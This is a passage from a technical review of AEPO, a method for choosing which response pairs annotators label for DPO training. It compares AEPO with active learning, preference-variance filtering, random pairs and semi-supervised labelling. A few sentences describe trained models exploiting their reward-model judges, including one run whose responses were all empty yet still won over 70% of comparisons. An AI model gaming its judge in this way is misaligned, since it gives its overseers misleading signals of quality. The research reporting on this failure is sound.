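Jinnai and Honda repeated the AlpacaFarm experiment once each at LoRA ranks 32 and 128. At rank 32, AEPO with λ = 1 scores 58.1% on Eurus, compared with 56.7% for West-of-4 and at most 57.0% for random pairs. At rank 128, AEPO loses its advantage over West-of-N. It scores 63.6% on Eurus to West-of-4's 63.7%, and a point lower than West-of-4 on PairRM, though it still beats random pairs by 3 points on Eurus. Random pairs with p = 0.8 reach 60.6% at this rank, slightly more than AEPO at rank 64, so a team might get a similar improvement by training more parameters instead of changing which responses it labels. Jinnai and Honda leave training all the weights to future work, and the rank-128 result makes that test more important.

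Jinnai and Honda also tested the AlpacaFarm models on four standard benchmarks to see whether the gains carry over to other tasks, with mixed results. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, AEPO scores 44.3% at λ = 1, below both West-of-8 (49.4%) and random pairs (46.4%). At λ = 0.5 it scores 49.7%. On WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, AEPO scores 77.9% at λ = 1 and West-of-8 scores 74.9%. Differences on ARC and HellaSwag are little more than a percentage point. Jinnai and Honda take the results as evidence that AEPO improves a wide range of tasks, but that claim is too strong for λ = 1, given its TruthfulQA score.

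Another test used the response pairs generated by Mistral to train Dolly, a 3-billion-parameter model from Databricks. Teams with little computing power might reuse existing data this way, although the selected responses are then typical of Mistral, not Dolly. When scored by Eurus, AEPO at λ = 1 has a win rate of 54.0%, compared with at most 52.1% for random pairs. When scored by PairRM, it shows no gain (53.9% against 54.1%).

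Replacing the DPO loss with hinge or KTO loss changes the results little. Hinge loss stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them is large enough, and KTO loss treats the chosen and rejected responses as separate good and bad examples. At LoRA rank 32 and λ = 1, AEPO's Eurus win rates are 58.5% with hinge loss and 58.8% with KTO, about 2 points above the best baseline in each case.

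In these tables, AEPO's OASST scores and win rates are identical for the DPO, hinge and KTO losses at every value of λ. At λ = 1, for instance, the score is 2.121 and the win rate is 58.26% with all three losses. The paper does not explain the repetition. The baselines' OASST figures change with the loss, as do AEPO's Eurus figures. Retraining with a different loss would normally change at least the last digits, so the Eurus results are safer to rely on.

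The test of other distance measures also contains a discrepancy. Its table gives an average Eurus reward of 1,151.5 for AEPO with the usual sentence embeddings at λ = 1, while the main table gives 1,105.0 for what seems to be the same configuration. The two tables give the same figures for random pairs and West-of-4. The gap of 46.5 is about three times the variation between runs, and Jinnai and Honda do not explain it. With the higher figure, AEPO would match West-of-N at about 5.5|D| labels instead of 4|D|. AEPO's average reward is 1,144.5 with BLEU as the distance measure and 1,184.7 with BLEURT-20, compared with 1,058.8 for random pairs. The higher reward with BLEURT-20 gives some support to Jinnai and Honda's expectation that AEPO will improve with better similarity measures.

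### Japanese commonsense morality

The remaining experiment comes closest to the situation that motivates AEPO. It uses JCommonsenseMorality, a dataset of short Japanese sentences describing morally wrong or acceptable acts. One pair contrasts throwing a stone into a shrine's offering box with throwing in a coin. According to *JCommonsenseMorality* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023), crowdworkers in Japan wrote the sentences, and three others judged each one. The majority decided the label, and only sentences with unanimous verdicts went into the test set.

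Jinnai and Honda used 800 sentences for training and 500 for testing. For each training sentence, CyberAgent's Japanese model calm2-7b-chat generated candidate responses about whether the act it described was wrong. Google's Gemma 2 9B was given the human verdict and scored the selected responses from 1 to 10 for agreement with it and for general quality. The larger Gemma 2 27B judged the trained models in the same way. Jinnai and Honda report that AEPO beat random pairs and West-of-N, but they give the main result only as a bar chart with an axis from 50% to 58%.

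This experiment probably does not test savings in human labels. People judged each act once, before the model had written any responses. Gemma can score two responses or 128 against the same verdict, and the extra scores take computing time but no human work. West-of-8 on all 800 sentences would have needed as many human verdicts as AEPO, but the equal-budget rule cut West-of-8 to 200 sentences and left 600 verdicts unused. The comparison does show which method makes better use of a limited number of Gemma's scores, but those are easier to get than human verdicts. Jinnai and Honda describe the labelling as semi-automatic and call for tests in which people judge the responses directly.

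The comparison omits a simpler use of the verdicts. Jinnai (2024), in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, made preference pairs directly from the same dataset, with the correct answer as chosen and the wrong one as rejected. This required no candidate responses and no scoring model. Training calm2-7b-chat on about 14,000 such pairs raised its accuracy from 55.6% to 78.4%, which shows that the verdicts can be used to train the model without selecting responses. The results don't show which method is better, because the AEPO experiment used only 800 sentences and measured win rate instead of accuracy.

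Jinnai also trained the model on general instructions, mostly translated from English, using OASST to choose the better response. Accuracy rose to 72.1% without any Japanese moral judgements, so about 70% of the improvement required no labels from the community. The remaining 6 points are still a reason to collect local labels, but a weaker one than the motivation for AEPO might suggest.

The encoder may also be poorly suited to Japanese. The only sentence encoder in Jinnai and Honda's list of models is all-mpnet-base-v2. Its Hugging Face model card lists English as its only language and notes that, by default, it ignores everything after the first 384 word pieces. An English vocabulary probably splits Japanese into many small pieces, so the end of a long response may not affect the distances. Jinnai and Honda expect better encoders to help, and a multilingual one is the obvious choice here.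 If the distances reflect little of what the Japanese responses mean, AEPO's lead on this test must come from something else the encoder detects, such as the length or format of a response.

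## When another way of saving labels fits better

AEPO keeps every instruction and shows annotators one pair of responses for each. A team could instead label fewer instructions, pick the pairs that would teach the current model most, or use a model to extend a small set of human labels.

### Labelling fewer instructions

Some instructions teach a model very little, whichever pair the annotator sees. Asked "Are you an AI assistant?", a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Asked how to hack a computer, it might refuse or give detailed help. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measured this difference as

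$$\text{PVar}(x)=\operatorname{Var}_{y_i,\,y_j}\left[\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)\right],$$

where y_i and y_j are responses sampled from the model and r is a reward model's score. The value is 0 if all responses score the same, and it approaches 0.25 if every comparison is completely one-sided.

Guo and colleagues proved that an instruction's DPO gradient, which sets the size of the training step, is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore halves the limit. An instruction with low variance always produces a small step, though one with high variance may too. The proof uses the reward implied by the model being trained, so estimating the variance with a separate reward model adds an error that depends on how much the two models' rewards differ.

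They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the half of the instructions with the highest variance. Compared with training on a random half, this raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark by 0.2 to 3.4 points. They also trained Llama on only the top 10% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 instructions. Its win rate was 34.3%, compared with 32.5% after training on the full dataset.

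The 10% result is less impressive than it looks because the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random 10% of the data. The model trained on all the data peaked after 64% of it, so a small random sample might also have done well. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, although Guo and colleagues describe them as human.

This method could be combined with AEPO, since it selects instructions and AEPO selects responses. Keeping a tenth of 6,400 instructions would cut the number of labels AEPO needs from 12,800 to 1,280. However, relying on the reward model's scores might lead the team to discard the wrong instructions. If every answer about serving customers drinks in used cups gets a similar score, the team would drop a question on which Japanese annotators have a clear view.

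### Active learning

In active learning, a team uses the current model to decide which examples people should label next, trains the model on the new labels, and repeats. The usual criteria are how uncertain the model is about an example and how different the example is from those already labelled.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, apply this to preference pairs. In each round of their experiments, the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 instructions, which gives 3,000 possible pairs. The method selects 50 for labelling, trains the model on them with DPO, and then generates new responses. It selects the pairs with the highest value of

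$$\sqrt{g^{\top}V^{-1}g},\qquad g=\nabla r_\theta(x,y_1)-\nabla r_\theta(x,y_2).$$

Here r_θ is the reward implied by the current model, and g describes how the model's weights would have to change to separate the two responses. The matrix V is the sum of gg^⊤ over the pairs already selected, so a new pair scores lower if it would change the model in a similar way. If nine earlier pairs pointed in one direction and one pointed in another, a new pair in the first direction would score a third as high as one in the second.

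This requires a backward pass through the language model for the candidate responses, while AEPO needs only a sentence encoder. Lin and colleagues reduce the computation by using LoRA gradients and compressing each one to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same length because the rule would otherwise favour short responses.

In tests with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarising Reddit posts and answering long-form questions, ActiveDPO generally earned higher average rewards than random selection and two earlier active methods. In one setting, its lead had almost disappeared by the last round. The same reward model labelled the pairs and graded the results, a weakness that AEPO's main tests avoid.

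### Planning all the comparisons at once

The closest alternative to AEPO also chooses pairs before anyone has labelled anything. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate a large pool of responses and then spread a fixed number of comparisons across all the instructions together. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the trained model's shortfall from the best achievable one is at most

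$$\frac{C}{n}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\right),$$

where n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. Σ_D measures how much the planned comparisons reveal about each direction in which the model's parameters could change, and † denotes a form of inverse. I measures how much an error in each direction would affect the model's behaviour. They also proved a lower bound of the same form, so a poor choice of pairs puts a limit on any training method that uses the labels.

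To see how the rule divides a labeling budget, suppose responses differ in only two independent ways, length and tone, and I gives length four times the weight of tone. If a share w of the comparisons contrasts length and the rest contrast tone, the trace is 4/w + 1/(1 − w). An equal split gives 10, while devoting two-thirds of the comparisons to length gives the minimum, 9. AEPO can't balance its labels this way because it scores each instruction separately, so it might use all 6,400 comparisons to contrast long answers with short ones.

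The best plan depends on the ideal model's parameters, which nobody knows in advance, so Han and colleagues use the SFT model's parameters instead. In simulations, this worked almost as well as knowing the right values. Drawing pairs in proportion to the SFT model's probabilities worked badly because it kept comparing the most likely responses. With real text, a team draws pairs this way when it samples two responses at random. The result supports selecting from a larger pool, but it also casts some doubt on AEPO's preference for typical responses.

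The language-model tests are less conclusive. In the one most like AEPO's setting, GPT-2-large wrote eight continuations for each of 175 film-review prompts, and the method picked one pair for each prompt. The model trained on those pairs got more reward for a given distance from its starting point than one trained on arbitrary pairs. In another test, judged by GPT-4.1, Pythia-2.8B did better with pairs selected from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset than with arbitrary ones. The reported results used at least 80,400 pairs, half of the pool, so they give little evidence about how the method would work for a team with few labels. Both language models are also small and old.

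### One dataset or one for each model

AEPO lets a team send all its pairs to annotators in one batch. Anyone with the saved responses, the encoder and the value of λ can recompute the selection and check why a pair is in the dataset. Reproducing a choice made by ActiveDPO requires the model from that round. ActiveDPO would also need 128 rounds to collect 6,400 comparisons at 50 per round, and the team would have to wait for the annotators in each round.

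Active learning has an advantage because different models may need different data. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one version its best win rate gave the other its worst. This is a problem for anyone hoping to label one dataset and reuse it for every model. AEPO's mixed results when Dolly trained on Mistral's responses also suggest that reuse can be a problem.

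AEPO's dataset also depends partly on the model, because the candidates normally come from the model in training. But AEPO does not use that model's uncertainty about the candidates. Jinnai and Honda consider AEPO compatible with active learning but did not test a combination. A team could, for example, use AEPO to find one pair per instruction and then ActiveDPO's score to decide which of those pairs to label first.

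### Random pairs as a rival

Selection may also matter less than these methods assume. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares active selection with random selection in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new responses as it trains. The active rule first picks the instructions on which the model's responses are least predictable, then picks, from those instructions, the response pairs with the largest gap in the model's implied reward.

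The table gives their results with GPT-5 models as judges. The first three rows are for general instructions from UltraFeedback, and the others are for harmlessness. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | Judge | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, active (%) | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
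| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 | +0.31 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 78.5 | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 65.1 | +0.33 | +0.79 |

Random pairs do better in every comparison, by 3.4 to 18.7 points. Active selection preserves general ability slightly better on harmlessness, but each training cycle takes about 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time matters less if people provide the labels, since three minutes of computing costs little compared with paying people to label a batch.

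With weaker judges, a high win rate could hide serious damage. Qwen3-1.7B, trained for harmlessness on random pairs with a DeBERTa reward model as the judge, won 97.9% of comparisons while its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. In one Gemma-2B run with another reward model, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the win rate was above 70%. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection helps prevent such collapses, but their results are mixed. On UltraFeedback with the DeBERTa judge, active selection lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 9.4 points, while random pairs raised it by 1.1.

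These failures weaken the evidence for ActiveDPO, whose question-answering tests used the same DeBERTa model to label pairs and grade the results. AEPO's main results also rely on reward models, but its benchmark scores show no sign of a collapse.

The study is weaker evidence against AEPO itself. Oh and colleagues tested a single active rule and acknowledge that methods based on diversity might behave differently. Their rule can also choose pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and labelling those pairs teaches the model little. Lin and colleagues make this criticism of a similar rule, which did worse than random selection on Llama-2 in their tests. AEPO does not use the model's reward gap.

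Oh and colleagues suspect that selection adds little because a modern model's own samples are already varied and informative enough, which would be a more serious problem for AEPO. AEPO's lead over random pairs on AlpacaFarm was already small with a Mistral model from 2023, and it could be smaller still with a newer one. Oh and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues neither cite AEPO nor compare their methods with it, so their results don't show how AEPO would perform against those methods.

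### The missing good response

AEPO never estimates quality before labelling, so it can pass over the best response a model wrote. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that this kind of omission is harmful. Under one of their theorems, DPO leaves the probability of a high-reward response unchanged if that response could never appear in the preference data. This can't be exactly true of a neural network, because all responses share the same weights, so training on one changes the probability of others.

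Their experiments are more persuasive. They sorted five responses to each UltraFeedback instruction by a reward model's score and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of chosen and rejected responses. When the rejected response was always the worst, improving the chosen one from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected one varied. In another test that kept the chosen responses the same, widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses added at most 1.4 points.

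If the quality of a model's responses follows a normal distribution and AEPO picks two without regard to quality, the better one is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above average. The best of four would be 1.03 above, and the best of eight 1.42. This likely loss in quality may explain why West-of-8 does so much better than AEPO when a team can label all eight responses.

Quality can't be the whole explanation, though. With equal budgets, West-of-4 should have better chosen responses than AEPO, yet it scored lower on AlpacaFarm with Eurus as the judge. Pan and colleagues also used responses from several models, which probably differ more in quality than samples from a single one. They found that making 10% of the data on-policy, with rejected responses written by the model being trained, raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good. With poor chosen responses,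 the gain was only 1.9 points.

A team that already has excellent responses may not need comparisons. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the best responses alone, it reached 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for DPO with the same chosen responses and newly generated rejected ones.

### Extending human labels by machine

A model trained on a few thousand human labels can also label many more pairs itself. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) began with 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback, and trained a Mistral 7B model on them with DPO. The model then wrote two responses to each new instruction and labelled the one with the higher implied reward as chosen. They repeated this for three rounds and gave less weight to the 10% of labels that looked least certain.

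| Training | Original labels used | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Length-corrected win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the starting set | 3.3% | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Zephyr, trained on the full dataset | 100% | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| Spread Preference Annotation | 3.3% | 21.1 | 15.4 |

Correcting for length shrinks the lead over Zephyr from 11.1 points to 3.6, so much of the improvement seems to come from longer responses. The saving in labels is still large. After two rounds, a starting set of 0.8% gave a length-corrected win rate of 10.4%, and a starting set of 10% gave 18.5%.

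AEPO could select the pairs for the starting set, but the benefit might be small. Kim and colleagues tried three random starting sets and got uncorrected win rates of 19.7% to 20.1%. The corrected rates varied more, from 13.8% to 16.4%.

In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) instead use single responses that nobody has compared, such as those in existing fine-tuning datasets. They compute the model's reward for each labelled response and find the threshold that best separates chosen from rejected ones. Unlabelled responses above the threshold are then labelled good, and those below it bad. Training relies on the human labels at first and gradually gives more weight to these automatic labels. A Mistral 7B model trained with 1% of UltraFeedback's labels beat strong baselines that used 10%.

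Lee and colleagues also prove that a threshold separating all the chosen responses from all the rejected ones exists with high probability, but only if the two groups' average rewards are very far apart. For a 95% probability with 600 labelled pairs and the same spread σ in both groups, the averages must differ by about 9σ. Real rewards overlap far more than this condition allows, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

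Both methods are risky for the communities that AEPO is meant to help. The starting labels reflect the group's preferences, but the model determines how those preferences apply to everything else. Results on UltraFeedback don't show how well this works for people, because its labels don't come from people. A team using either method should set aside some human labels to check the model's labels.

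### Which method to choose

AEPO suits a team that must rely on human judgement and can generate responses cheaply. The case for it is stronger when the judges are experts, since Lee and colleagues put an expert comparison at $10 to $30. At that rate, 6,400 comparisons would cost $64,000 to $192,000, and a few days of computing to choose them well would add little to the bill. Before spending the whole budget, the team should label both AEPO pairs and random pairs for a few hundred instructions, because random selection is free and may do nearly as well.

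If the team trusts a machine judge, it has little reason to stop at two labels per instruction. It can use West-of-N as designed, which also makes the chosen responses better. It can then use preference variance to remove instructions whose responses all score alike. The main danger is that the model learns to exploit the judge, so the team needs to evaluate the result with a different judge and some ordinary benchmarks.

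For a dataset that other people will use, AEPO's fixed selection is more practical than active learning. The publisher should also release the unlabelled candidates so that others can label different pairs for their own models. Han and colleagues' planned comparisons are a promising alternative if one target model matters most and the team can compute its gradients.

A team that retrains its model repeatedly should start by labeling random pairs of responses from the latest version. ActiveDPO is worth trying when each label is expensive and annotators can respond quickly between rounds, but the team should adopt it only if it beats random selection on its own model.
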